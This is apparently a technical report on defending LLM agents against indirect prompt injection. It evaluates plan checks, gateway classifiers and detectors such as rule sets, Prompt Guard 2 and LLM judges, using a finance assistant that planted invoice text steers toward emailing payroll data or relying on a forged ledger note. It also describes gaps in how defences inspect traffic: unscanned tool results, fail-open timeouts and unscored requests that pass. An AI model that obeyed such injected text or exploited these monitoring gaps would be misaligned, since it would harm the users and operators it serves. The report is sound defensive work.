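Wang also tested a keyword filter, which looks for phrases known from earlier injections. It detected none of the attacks in 320 runs across four models. This was predictable because Wang had written the injected passages without such phrases, but a real attacker can do the same. The result supports the NCSC's wariness of filters that block known phrases. Trained classifiers might do better, but the study didn't include one.

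The paper proposes two checks that examine the plan instead of the incoming text. The first, GoalAnchorCheck, uses the planner's own model to score how well each step matches the stated goal, from 0 to 1, and flags the plan if the average is below 0.4. It flagged 84–95% of GPT-5's attacked plans, depending on the attack, but only 2–23% of Llama-3.3-70B's. Averaging is a weakness because ordinary steps can hide a harmful one. If four steps score 0.9 and the fifth scores 0, the average is 0.72 and the plan passes.

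The other check, CrossAgentConsensus, has a model from a different family plan for the same goal without seeing the injected passage. It flags the original plan if the edit distance between the two plans is above 0.4. It flagged 80–100% of Llama-3.3-70B's attacked plans and 43–89% of GPT-4o's. Between them, the two checks flagged 59–100% of attacked plans, depending on the model and the attack.

These rates cover only attacked plans, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for either check. DeepSeek-R1's results suggest that false alarms could be common. CrossAgentConsensus flagged all of DeepSeek-R1's attacked plans, although none differed from the model's benign plans. The check uses only a plan and a reference plan, so with the same reference it would also have flagged the identical plan without an attack.

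Other models would probably trigger false alarms too. GPT-5's benign coding plans were 0.45 apart on average and o1's benign finance plans 0.54, both above the threshold of 0.4. Plans from two different model families would probably be even further apart. The reference planner also misses legitimate information. In the finance example, it would not have read the note about restated travel costs, so the extra step the note justifies would increase the distance between the plans.

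Wang claims that the two checks together beat three older methods in 15 of 16 comparisons. These were the keyword filter, the self-critique described above and a test in which the planner's model labels each step safe or unsafe. The paper's detailed figures show 11 wins, two ties and three losses, and four of the wins come from flagging DeepSeek-R1's unchanged plans. Since the comparison ignores false alarms, a checker that flagged every plan would have won or tied all 16.

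### What a better measurement needs

A tester first needs to know how much plans vary without an attack. For the finance report, they could run the same harmless request 20 times, which gives 190 pairs of plans to compare. An attacked plan is suspicious only if it differs more from the benign plans than they usually differ from one another. The benign runs should also include a harmless document wherever the attacked runs have a hostile one. Wang's benign runs had no added passage, so some of the change under attack may have come from the extra text itself.

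Attacked runs also need repeating, because their outcomes vary. Jia and colleagues replayed tasks up to the point where an agent first read an injection, then let the agent continue from there several times. For most models without reasoning, two continuations had the same outcome 90–99% of the time. With reasoning, this fell to 65–94%. For comparison, two runs of an agent that follows an injection 80% of the time would match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). On three of the four groups of tasks, Qwen3-8B with reasoning needed 3–11 runs per task for the majority result to have a 90% chance of matching the more likely outcome.

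*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that ordinary test scores based on one run per task also varied, by 2.2–6.0 percentage points, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. A small apparent improvement from a defence can therefore be noise. In PlanFlip, adding the two plan checks lowered Qwen-Plus's attack success rate from 0.69 to 0.62, which is only two fewer successful attacks in 32 runs.

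Repeated runs also show what a persistent attacker could achieve. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five hijacking tasks on an agent 25 times each. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% after repeated attempts. The higher figure is probably more realistic if an attacker can send many emails or documents to the same agent.

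The measurement also needs a judge that is independent of the planner, the critic and the defence, and doesn't know which plans came from attacked runs. Wang used outside judges for only two of the nine models, so there is no independent score for GPT-5 or o1. The tester should check how consistent the judge is. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, a judge model scored the same recorded runs three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for one model and 0.79 for another, about the same as when the agents repeated the tasks from the start. Even consistent judges can share a mistake, so a person should read a sample of the plans.

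Finally, a tester should record what the agent does, because it might skip a harmful step in its plan or take one that isn't in the plan. PlanFlip used simulated tools, so it cannot show how often a corrupted plan would have caused harm.

Jia and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent makes a tool call that changes something and contains the attacker's details, such as an account number. The official test in AgentDojo, the benchmark they used, requires the agent to achieve the attacker's whole goal. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning on banking tasks, the success rate was 48% by the broader definition and 34% by AgentDojo's. A payment to the attacker with the wrong subject line counts only under the broader definition, but the user still loses the money. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* describes WASP, a benchmark for web agents that separates partial progress from completion of the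 attacker's goal. Reporting both would prevent confusion about what a success rate includes.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a competition in which most scenarios combined two tests. Software checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a judge model checked whether the agent's final response concealed the attack. Concealment matters because users often read only the final response. CAISI also recommends reporting each type of harm separately, because an average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as the theft and deletion of a user's files.

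For the finance report, the tester could log which files the assistant opened, who received the email and whether the assistant checked the totals before sending it. A log of tool calls would not expose a false fact about which ledger is current, so the tester would also need to compare the finished report with known correct figures. Running the same attacks with the gateway classifier on and off would show how much harm it prevents. The reduction in harm could be smaller than the tester would expect from the classifier's recall, because some of the injections it flags would never have changed the plan.

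## Deciding what the gateway inspects and what it does with a flag

A classifier can flag only the text that the gateway sends it. Recall tests normally give the classifier every injection, so their results don't account for injections that a live gateway never sends it. An operator therefore has to choose which text to inspect and where in the agent loop to do so, and then decide what the gateway should do when text is flagged.

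### One task, request by request

Suppose the finance assistant uses the Chat Completions format, which OpenAI introduced and many other providers accept. Each request contains a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. The table shows where the text of the finance task goes and which parts a classifier reads if it checks only the latest user message.

| Text | Where it travels | Does the classifier read it? |
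|---|---|---|
| The operator's standing rules | A system message | No |
| The analyst's request | A user message | Yes |
| A supplier's email that she pastes in | The same user message | Yes, as if she had written it |
| Tool names, descriptions and arguments | A separate list outside the messages | No |
| Earlier exchanges | Older user and assistant messages | No |
| The assistant's written plan and tool calls | Assistant messages | No |
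| Search results and file contents | Tool messages | No |

Memory entries and attached documents have no field of their own. The application usually puts them in the system message or the user message, and this classifier reads them only when they are in the latest user message.

The first request contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the analyst's message. The classifier reads her message, finds nothing wrong and lets the request through, and the model asks for a search. The second request repeats the contents of the first and adds the search call and the list of files. Her message is still the latest one from a user, so the classifier reads it again. The third request adds the supplier's invoice, but the classifier still reads only her message. It does the same for all twelve requests, so it never reads the invoice.

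Microsoft documents this default for Chat Completions in the classic version of its Foundry platform, where the Prompt Shields injection detector checks the latest user content. Checking the last message regardless of its role would cover the invoice but leave other gaps. According to Google Cloud's *SanitizeUserPrompt policy*, the company's Apigee gateway by default extracts only the text in the last part of the last message. If the analyst's message has a pasted email in one part and her question in the next, the gateway extracts only the question. Models can also request several tool calls at once. If the assistant opens three files in one pass, a rule that reads only the last result misses two of them.

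A better rule is to inspect everything that has changed since the previous request. The gateway can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each message it has scored, then skip any message whose hash matches a stored one and score the rest. An altered plan, like those in Patlan and colleagues' tests, would then count as new text, and so would a summary of earlier messages. The rule should also cover tool descriptions. Microsoft (2026) warns that a changed description can redirect an agent as effectively as a changed system prompt.

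Scoring only the new text in each request also saves money when a service charges by the token, as some do, including Google's screening service, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. If the first request has 4,000 tokens and each of the next eleven adds 2,000, scoring every request in full means reading 180,000 tokens, while scoring only the new text means reading 26,000.

The drawback is that the classifier classifies each passage without the earlier ones, so it may miss an instruction that makes sense only alongside them. But sending more text at once may not help. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, a guide to using Google's service with Kong's gateway, warns that combining several messages reduces accuracy.

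### What never reaches the gateway

Model providers run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers. The server fetches a page and gives it to the model within a single call. The gateway handles the request before the search and the response after it, so it cannot inspect the page before the model uses it to plan. An operator who needs that inspection can switch to a search tool run by the application, so that results pass through the gateway before reaching the model.

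Some providers also store the conversation, so the application sends only new text and an identifier for the rest. A gateway that has inspected every earlier request misses little of the conversation. However, it cannot rescan old text after a classifier update, and the stored history may include results from provider-run tools that the gateway never received.

Much of an agent's other traffic stays on one machine, where its software opens files, saves memories and passes messages between agents. This text can change a plan only after it enters a request to a model, and the gateway can inspect that request unless a component reaches the model by another route. For example, if a small local model summarises invoices for the assistant, it may follow an injection in one of them, and the gateway will receive only the summary.

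Hosted products also have exclusions. Microsoft applies its agent guardrails only to agents built in its Foundry Agent Service, even if an operator has registered others in the same control panel. The guardrails can inspect tool calls and results only for tools that support inspection. Microsoft lists eight such tools, including Azure AI Search and Browser Automation, but MCP servers are not among them.

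An operator can look for these gaps by putting a different harmless code word in a web page, a file, a memory entry and a tool description. After running a task that uses all four, they can check the gateway's logs to see whether each word appeared there before the model first read it.

### Four points in the loop

A gateway that handles both model requests and tool traffic can inspect text at four points.

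| Point | What a check can read | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The whole request, including earlier tool results | Adds to the wait for a reply, unless it runs alongside the model | High if the gateway rescans the history on every pass |
| After the model | The written plan, the requested tool call or the final answer | Holds up or interrupts streamed text | Usually low, but the operator has already paid for the model's output |
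| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments | One check per call | Low, since the text is short and fixed rules may be enough |
| After a tool result | The full result, before the model reads it | One check per call | One scan per result, though files can be long |

A check after each tool result is the most direct protection against indirect injection, because it inspects the invoice before it reaches the planner and has a record of which tool returned it. It misses pasted text, memory entries and tool descriptions. An input check, which runs before the model, can cover those as well as tool results. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway with all four kinds of check, lists injected tool results among the things its input check looks for. An operator who can run only one check should therefore probably choose the input check, provided it inspects more than the user's message.

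The remaining two points expose an injection's effects. For example, a check could detect an outside address in the email before the assistant sends the report. *OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) tests a system that spreads its checks over ten points in gateways for the open-source agent OpenClaw. On 80 hand-written cases, a model-assisted scanner for tool results raised the share of attacks blocked from 45.5% to 54.5%. Adding rules about tool calls raised it to 95.5%. The rules blocked 18 more of the 44 attacks, which equals the number of tool-abuse cases in the test. Those cases include callers without permission and forbidden commands, so the second increase shows the value of access rules but provides little evidence about detecting injections.

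A gateway can avoid some of the delay caused by checking input before the model runs. TrueFoundry's *Prompt Injection Defense at the Gateway* describes running the input check and the model call at the same time, and cancelling the call if the check fails. This is safe as long as nothing happens outside the model until the application acts on the model's reply. A tool run by the provider breaks that condition because it may act before the check finishes.

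Checking the model's output is harder when the application streams replies to the user word by word. TrueFoundry's gateway skips output checks on streamed replies. Kong warns that unsafe text may appear briefly before its gateway cuts the stream. Bifrost, another gateway, holds the reply until it is complete and then checks it, which removes the benefit of streaming. For an agent's intermediate passes, holding the reply is the easiest choice to defend, since users don't need to see a tool call as it is generated.

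### What four hosted services read

The table draws on Microsoft's documentation, AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, Google Cloud's overview and Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*. AWS is Amazon's cloud business, and Cloudflare runs a network that filters traffic to websites.

| Service | What it checks for injections | How it separates trusted from untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
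| Azure Prompt Shields | User prompts, marked documents and, for agents, tool results | Separate checks for attacks by the user and attacks hidden in third-party content |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | In its InvokeModel interface, only text the application has tagged | The application tags user input and leaves the system prompt untagged |
| Google Model Armor | Each prompt or response that the caller sends, on its own | The caller decides what to send |
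| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps | Prompts in JSON requests to addresses labelled as AI endpoints | It locates the prompt within the request but doesn't sort it by author |

Tags keep the detector from reading the operator's system prompt, which it might flag because system prompts and attacks can both tell a model what it is and how to behave. But somebody has to remember to add the tags. On Bedrock's InvokeModel interface, the prompt-attack filter doesn't run on a request without tags, although the other content filters still check the whole request, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. An operator who tested only the other filters might assume that this one was working too. AWS also recommends a new random ending for the tag on every request, so that an attacker can't imitate the closing tag and place hostile text outside the inspected area.

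AWS suggests that developers may want to leave search results from trusted sources untagged. The finance assistant's document store includes suppliers' invoices, so it is safer to decide what to tag by who wrote the text than by where the company keeps it.

Microsoft's equivalent for documents in a Chat Completions prompt is a pair of delimiters, and its indirect-attack check scans only the text between them. A feature called Spotlighting, which is off by default, encodes the documents in base-64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy. It makes the documents longer, and Microsoft doesn't yet support it for agents. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the one on its model, so if the agent's guardrail has no control for tool results, nothing scans them.

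Model Armor's coverage depends on the product that calls it, so knowing that a company uses it is little help in judging which injections it could catch. By default, Apigee sends the last part of the last message, while agentgateway, an independent gateway, sends the system prompt, the message text and the tool results. Model Armor can read PDFs, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the integration it describes doesn't screen documents. Model Armor also doesn't decode encoded text.

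Cloudflare's position in the network matters more than its detector. Its firewall usually sits in front of the application, so it inspects the analyst's request on its way to the assistant. The invoice travels in the assistant's own requests to the model, which take another route. To inspect those, the operator would have to put the model's endpoint behind the firewall as well. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) says that the service scans the whole request body when it doesn't recognise the format, which avoids missing the prompt but can cause false alarms.

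### Choosing a response to a flag

Logging is the usual first step. Google and Cloudflare both advise operators to record flags without acting on them, then turn on blocking after reviewing the results. Logging alone doesn't protect anyone during the trial, and the logs may contain payroll figures or private emails. Some products also limit where it can be used. Microsoft's guardrails, for example, can log without blocking for a model but not for an agent.

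Blocking suits a high-confidence flag on a request the user can easily resend, but it is more disruptive in the middle of a task. When Microsoft's service flags a tool result, the agent stops working, so one false alarm on the ninth file could leave the analyst without a report. Retrying may not help, because if the application resends the same history, the gateway will find the same passage and block the request again until somebody removes the passage.

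The gateway can remove hostile text itself and let the task continue. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway* describes a setting that blocks and redacts content, and PRISM cleans suspicious tool results before the agent saves them, which also keeps the hostile text out of later sessions. Removal works best when the hostile passage is separate from the useful text, such as a comment below a web article. TrueFoundry prefers blocking, because an incomplete removal leaves a compromised request that looks clean. The gateway can also remove too much. If it deleted the genuine note about restated travel costs, the assistant would finish the report with the wrong total, so the application should tell the analyst what is missing.

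An uncertain flag may justify restricting the agent without stopping it. PRISM adds up suspicious signals over a session and lets old ones expire. At a low total, it adds a warning to the prompt. At a higher total, it blocks risky tools, and above that it stops the agent from creating sub-agents. Suppose the classifier gives a middling score to the departmental summary that asks readers to send corrections to the audit team. The assistant could keep reading and drafting without its email tool, and if the flag was a false alarm, the analyst would only have to send the report herself.

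Asking a person makes sense when the flag is uncertain and the next action is hard to undo. The question should show the flagged passage, its source and the action that is waiting, because the analyst can't judge a bare warning. Such questions should also be rare, or she will start approving requests without reading them. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a "managed challenge" for moderate scores, which tests the visitor rather than the text. This can deter automated direct attacks, but in an indirect injection the visitor is an honest analyst who would pass.

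### Delay, timeouts and missing scores

Few delay figures have been published, and they are hard to compare. Microsoft estimates 50–100 milliseconds for each inspection point, depending on the length of the text and the number of controls, but gives no test conditions. In a twelve-pass task with one tool call on each of the first eleven passes, Microsoft's design would make 24 checks: one on the user's request, eleven on tool calls, eleven on tool results and one on the final answer. These checks would add 1.2–2.4 seconds, which is tolerable for a finance report.

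A detector that calls a language model can be far slower. PRISM's scanner applies quick local rules first and sends only some suspicious results to a model. Li's 80-case test used qwen3:8b as the model, running locally with a 20-second limit. With the scanner on, half the cases took less than 0.2 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% took about 12.5 seconds or longer. Without it, 95% finished within 0.6 milliseconds. These times come from a test program, not a live gateway, but they show why an operator should ask for the slowest times as well as the average.

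Every gateway needs a time limit for the classifier and a rule for what happens when the classifier exceeds it. A gateway that fails open sends the request on without a score, and one that fails closed rejects it. Among Google's products, Apigee returns an error by default if Model Armor fails, while the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. An operator who moved from Apigee to the Agent Platform could therefore start letting unchecked requests through when Model Armor fails, without having changed any of the classifier's settings.

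Cloudflare's scores have a similar problem. They run from 1 to 99, with low numbers indicating a likely injection, but a score of 100 means the service did not score the request, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. A rule that blocks scores below 20 therefore lets every unscored request through. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe a two-second limit on each analysis, after which the firewall uses whatever results it has. They wrote before Cloudflare added injection detection, so the limit may have changed.

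TrueFoundry recommends failing open on most routes, which means letting requests through when the classifier fails, because otherwise an outage at the classifier's provider takes the application down too. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions. It is harder to justify for an agent that can email company accounts to strangers, especially since longer text takes longer to check, so an attacker could cause a timeout by writing a long document.

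PRISM takes a middle course by adding a small amount to the session's risk when the scanner fails. Partly because of that addition, PRISM blocked some harmless training material that quoted attacks when it had no working scanner. Its false-positive rate in the test was 19.4% without the scanner and 13.9% with it.

For the finance assistant, the rule could depend on the next action. If a check times out, the assistant can continue drafting, but the gateway holds the email until a later check succeeds or the analyst approves it. The logs should count unscored requests separately from benign ones, because a filter that didn't run can't report a match. Apigee records whether all, some or none of Model Armor's filters ran.

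## Parsing a request for injection patterns and choosing a detector

Before a gateway can score a request, it has to turn the request into text that a detector can read. This conversion affects the score, sometimes more than the choice of detector does.

### From a request to a score

Suppose the finance assistant has just opened the supplier's invoice, and the gateway receives its next request. The gateway first splits the new text by source, so that the invoice and any changed tool description become separate, labelled items. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on tool results, including Sheltron, which accepts a label for the type of source. On AgentDojo, Sheltron flagged 28.6% of harmless results when they were labelled "other", but only 10.6% when they were correctly labelled as tool results. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the two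 rates were 85.6% and 4.4%. But when Liu set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless results, the correct label lowered recall on AgentDojo from 30.3% to 20.1%. Splitting can also hide an instruction spread across two fields, because each part may look harmless alone.

Tool results often contain field names, tags and links, which cause false positives in some detectors. Removing the markup from software documentation lowered the false-positive rate of one detector, PIGuard, from 24.6% to 5.6%. But markup can also help a detector. The text detector in *BrowseSafe++* (2026) had an F1 score of 98.2 out of 100 on web pages in their original HTML and 90.6 on the same pages in Markdown, a simpler format. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are injections). The false-positive rate was just under 1% in both cases. If the model will receive the original HTML, the gateway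 should therefore score that version too.

Next, the gateway normalises characters. Unicode contains many characters that look alike and some that are invisible, so a word can look normal and still fail an exact comparison. Normalisation replaces look-alikes with one standard form, removes invisible characters and evens out the spacing. It can also damage legitimate text. One common form turns "10²" into "102", and removing invisible characters can break Persian spelling, which uses one. The gateway should therefore normalise a copy for the detector and forward the original. It also needs to record how positions in the two versions correspond so that it can remove a flagged passage or show it to the analyst.

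Decoding helps when a document contains text encoded in a format such as base64, which a model may be able to decode but a word-matching rule would miss. The gateway can score both the encoded and decoded versions. It should limit how much it decodes, because an email may carry several megabytes of encoded attachments, and discard results that aren't readable text. Treating encoded text as suspicious would cause false positives on a system that uses Microsoft's Spotlighting, which encodes documents deliberately.

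The gateway then splits long text into pieces, or windows. Prompt Guard 2, a pair of small detectors from Meta, accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends splitting longer prompts and scanning the windows in parallel. Most of the other detectors in Liu's study had no documented way of splitting text, so Liu cut off their input at the limit. An operator who does the same leaves any text past the limit unchecked.

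A 2,000-token invoice fills four windows of up to 512 tokens if the windows don't overlap, but an instruction that crosses a boundary is split between two of them. Starting each window 256 tokens after the previous one keeps any passage of up to 256 tokens whole in at least one window, but the detector then has to score seven windows instead of four.

According to Microsoft's *llm-content-safety policy*, its API gateway checks text in windows of 10,000 characters, which don't overlap unless the operator sets an overlap. The operator also has to turn on the gateway's check for prompt attacks. The gateway returns the same error code, 403, for a detected attack and for text over the length limit, so an application that records only the code can't distinguish an invoice rejected as a suspected attack from one rejected for its length.

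Finally, the gateway combines the window scores. *BrowseSafe++* uses the highest one, so an injection counts equally wherever it is on the page. Averaging the scores could hide an injection among harmless windows, just as PlanFlip's averaged plan check could miss a single harmful step. However, with the highest score, every extra window adds a chance of a false alarm. If a detector flags 1% of harmless windows, and errors in different windows are independent, it will flag about 7% of harmless seven-window invoices (1 − 0.99⁷). The highest score also doesn't reflect weak signs of an attack that build up across several windows.

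### Hand-written rules

A rule set is a list of text patterns, and it flags any input that matches at least one of them. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) built a rule set around four families of pattern. The table adds examples of harmless text that might trigger each family.

| Pattern family | What the rules look for | Harmless text that could match |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | Wording that tells the model to disregard its earlier directions | A policy update that replaces last year's guidance |
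| Request for hidden prompts | Attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt | A support ticket about how the assistant works |
| Persona change | Wording that gives the model a new identity or a part to play | A role-play exercise in a training manual |
| Encoded text | Signs that someone has disguised text with an encoding | An attachment, a file fingerprint or a tracking link |

Rules take very little compute to run, and an operator can see exactly which pattern matched, but detection depends heavily on an attack's wording. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) ran the rules from the open-source detector prompt-shield on 8,276 attacks from three collections that were not used to design the rules. They detected about 92% of explicit overrides, but only 35–45% of subtler indirect injections that lacked override keywords. Shire and Kim's small rule set detected only 3.5%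 of the injections in their main test.

Their collection also includes attacks that build a false context without an explicit override. None of the four families covers these attacks, so a rule can match one only by accident.

### Word-frequency models

A word-frequency model learns which words and phrases are more common in injections than in harmless text. A typical version, TF-IDF, gives each term in a text a value *x* that increases with the number of times it appears there and decreases with the number of training texts that contain it. Training then gives each term a weight *w*, positive if the term suggests an injection. The model adds everything up and converts the total, *z*, to a probability:

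z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

P(injection) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The departmental summary that asks readers to forward corrections to the audit team can serve as an example, with invented numbers. If the starting value *b* is −3.0, "forward" adds 1.1, "corrections" subtracts 0.4 and "audit team" adds 0.3, the total is −2.0 and the probability is 12%. If the summary said "pass on" instead of "forward", and that phrase added only 0.2, the probability would fall to 5%. Rewording a request can therefore change its score without changing its meaning, which is a weakness of the model. The model also has no way to represent who should do the forwarding.

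Models that count short runs of characters can recognise fragments of disguised words. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), Corll trained a model of this kind on 5,000 examples, pairing attacks with harmless texts of similar language, format and length to stop the model from using those features as shortcuts. On 524 test cases, the model detected 96% of the attacks and took less than a millisecond per check. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 had about the same precision, but it detected 44% of the attacks and typically took 49 milliseconds.

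This comparison favours Corll's model because its training examples followed the same selection rules as the test cases. Those cases also cover several kinds of attack that Prompt Guard 2 isn't designed to flag. Corll's training data was designed to cover four languages, whereas the smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 is built on a model without multilingual pretraining. The result still shows that a simple model can work well on text that resembles its training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that no type of detector was best in every test. Neural networks led overall, but a word-frequency model was competitive on a set of injections chosen to be difficult.

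### Small encoders and Prompt Guard 2

An encoder is a neural network that converts text into vectors but, unlike the agent's model, doesn't write a reply. Developers take an encoder that has already learned from general text and fine-tune it on labelled injections and harmless examples. It then turns each window of text into a probability as follows:

1. A tokeniser splits the text into tokens and adds a special marker at the start.
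2. A lookup table converts each token into a vector.
3. A series of layers updates each vector using the others, so the vector for "forward" comes to depend on the words before and after it.
4. A small final layer takes the vector at the start marker and produces two numbers, called logits: z_b for benign and z_m for malicious.
5. A formula converts the logits into a probability: P(malicious) = e^z_m ÷ (e^z_b + e^z_m).

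If z_b is 1 and z_m is 3, the probability is 88%. The sample code in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* returns the label with the larger logit, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. An operator who wants another threshold has to calculate the probability.

The two versions of Prompt Guard 2 are named 86M and 22M after the number of parameters in their layers. Including their lookup tables, they have about 279 million and 71 million parameters, which matters when planning memory. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the larger version takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19. Meta suggests the smaller version for English text where computing resources are limited.

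Meta also changed how the models learn from harmless text. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the right label with ever greater confidence, which can make it overfit to its harmless examples. Prompt Guard 2's training therefore uses a quantity called energy:

E = −log(e^z_b + e^z_m)

A harmless example with logits of 8 and −8 has an energy of about −8, while one with logits of 2 and −2 has an energy of about −2. Both get the right label, but a penalty on very negative energies pushes training towards the smaller logits. In Meta's own test, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 21.2% for the previous version and 97.5% for the new 86M model. Meta credits the new training objective, but it also expanded the training data. The test used jailbreaks, which are attempts to override a model's safety rules, so it provides little evidence about detecting injections in invoices.

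In Liu's tests on tool results, also at a 1% false-positive rate, the 86M model caught 69.4% of injections on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. It rarely flagged harmless results at its default threshold, so it is a reasonable first filter.

Prompt Guard 2 misses some injections because it is designed to flag only explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. The previous version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions, but Meta dropped it because the category was "too broad to be useful". A "benign" label therefore doesn't mean that the text is safe for an agent to read.

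The form of the training examples seems to matter more than the attacks they contain. PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections on BIPIA, a benchmark whose emails, tables and code answers resemble some of its training data, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. PIGuard had also seen most of the attack instructions that Liu placed in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of the tool results containing attacks it had seen and 55.8% of those containing attacks it hadn't. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, had trained on examples that resembled tool results and shared no data with either benchmark.

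### The finance report, a rule set and an encoder

The table gives the predicted results of running five passages from the finance assistant's documents through a rule set with the four pattern families and an encoder like Prompt Guard 2. The predictions are based on the detectors' designs, not on measurements.

| Passage | Rule set | Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| A blunt order in the invoice to abandon the task and send payroll records to an outsider | Probably matches an override rule | High score |
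| The same request, politely worded and presented as part of the task | No match | Uncertain, probably low |
| The summary asking readers to forward corrections to the audit team | No match | Probably low |
| The genuine note that a later file restates the travel costs | No match | Low score |
| A forged note naming the wrong ledger as the current one | No match | Low score |

The first two passages contain the same request, but only the first includes an instruction to disregard something. A better encoder might catch the second, since sending payroll records outside the company is unusual. In a test of such cases, Munirathinam put reworded injections into 30 of 50 generated business documents. A combination of prompt-shield's rules and two other detectors, without prompt-shield's trained classifier, caught 22 of the 30. The combination's F1 score implies that it also flagged two of the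 20 clean documents.

The forged note is harder to detect because it states a false fact and doesn't ask for anything, so a rule has no override, persona or hidden request to match. An encoder could classify the note only by its vocabulary and tone, which an attacker can copy from a real note.

More training wouldn't solve this. If the genuine and forged notes have the same wording, a detector that reads only the text must give them the same score, so any threshold that catches one also flags the other. If one note in 200 were forged, flagging all of them would cause 199 false alarms for each attack caught. Telling the notes apart requires knowing who wrote them and which ledger the finance department uses, and neither fact is in the text.

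OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, and that classifiers screening an agent's inputs don't usually catch the fully developed ones. OpenAI compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

### A language model as judge

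A language model used as a judge can receive some of that context. Liu gave two general models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the user's request and one tool result, and asked whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. The score came from the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

At a 1% false-positive rate, the judges caught 54–78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks. The Horizon-Labs detector caught 82% and 100%, with only 308 million parameters and no access to the user's request. Access to the request was therefore not enough for the judges to beat a small detector with suitable training. Both judges are old, small models, and a current one would probably do better.

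Which attacks the judge catches also depends on what it is asked. Liu asked about actions, and on BIPIA the Qwen judge caught more than 60% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. An operator worried about false figures in a report would also need to ask about changes to the answer, which might cause more false alarms.

A judge is also the same kind of system that the attack aims to control. An attacker could include an instruction to answer "no", or an argument that the text is harmless. Corll therefore advises against using a model that can follow instructions as the first filter on every request. If the gateway reads only the judge's yes-or-no score, a hijacked judge can't call tools or send messages, but its verdict can still be wrong. Rules, word-frequency models and encoders can't follow instructions in the text,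 though an attacker can still look for wording that scores low.

### PromptSleuth and the attacker's intent

If attackers can always reword an instruction, a detector might do better to examine the instruction's purpose. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested this idea after comparing eight existing defences. Four were prompt templates that remind the model of its task or mark off the data. The others were Known-Answer, which gives the model a test question to see whether the input distracts it; SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer legitimate instructions; DataSentinel, a fine-tuned detector; and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find injections.

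The comparison had three difficulty levels. Easy used known attack techniques on prompts with a single task, Medium added new techniques, and Hard mixed several tasks in one prompt. On Easy, DataSentinel made no errors, while PromptArmor missed 3.7% of attacks and flagged 0.7% of benign prompts. The table shows how most of the defences performed on the other levels.

| Defence | Attacks missed, Medium | Attacks missed, Hard | Benign prompts flagged, Hard |
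|---|---|---|---|
| Four prompt templates | 88–99% | 31–38% | 83–90% |
| SecAlign | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 28% | 100% |
| PromptArmor | 12% | 35% | 12% |

Known-Answer missed every attack on Medium without flagging any benign prompts. DataSentinel's decline is the clearest sign that a detector can learn the wording of one set of attacks and fail on another. In another example, from an appendix, a fine-tuned model that missed no attacks in its original test missed 85 of 100 after the experimenters changed the attacks' content but kept their structure. Prompt Guard 2 86M, without further training, missed 59% of the original attacks and raised no false alarms.

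The results for the templates are harder to believe. On Medium, they supposedly flagged every benign prompt but at most 12% of attacks, so reversing their results would catch at least 88% of attacks with no false positives. Templates and SecAlign are meant to keep a model on its task, not to label inputs, so the false-positive rate is probably a poor measure of them.

The paper's own detector, also called PromptSleuth, uses a language model to summarise the system prompt and the user's input as short task descriptions of two to five words. It then labels each pair of tasks as related or unrelated, and treats an unrelated task as a sign of injection. With GPT-5 mini, it missed fewer than 0.1% of attacks on the new benchmark and flagged fewer than 0.1% of benign prompts. On AgentDojo, it missed 3.4% of attacks and flagged 2.4% of benign prompts, while PromptArmor missed 11.7% and flagged 3.6%.

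These results support looking at intent, but less strongly than they seem to. Wang and colleagues designed both the detector and the benchmark around the idea that an injection adds an unauthorised task. PromptArmor, the strongest rival, also uses a language model, so part of the detector's advantage over the other defences may come from the model rather than from comparing tasks. The choice of model matters, since in a test of 100 prompts GPT-4.1 nano missed 44% of attacks, while GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini made no errors.

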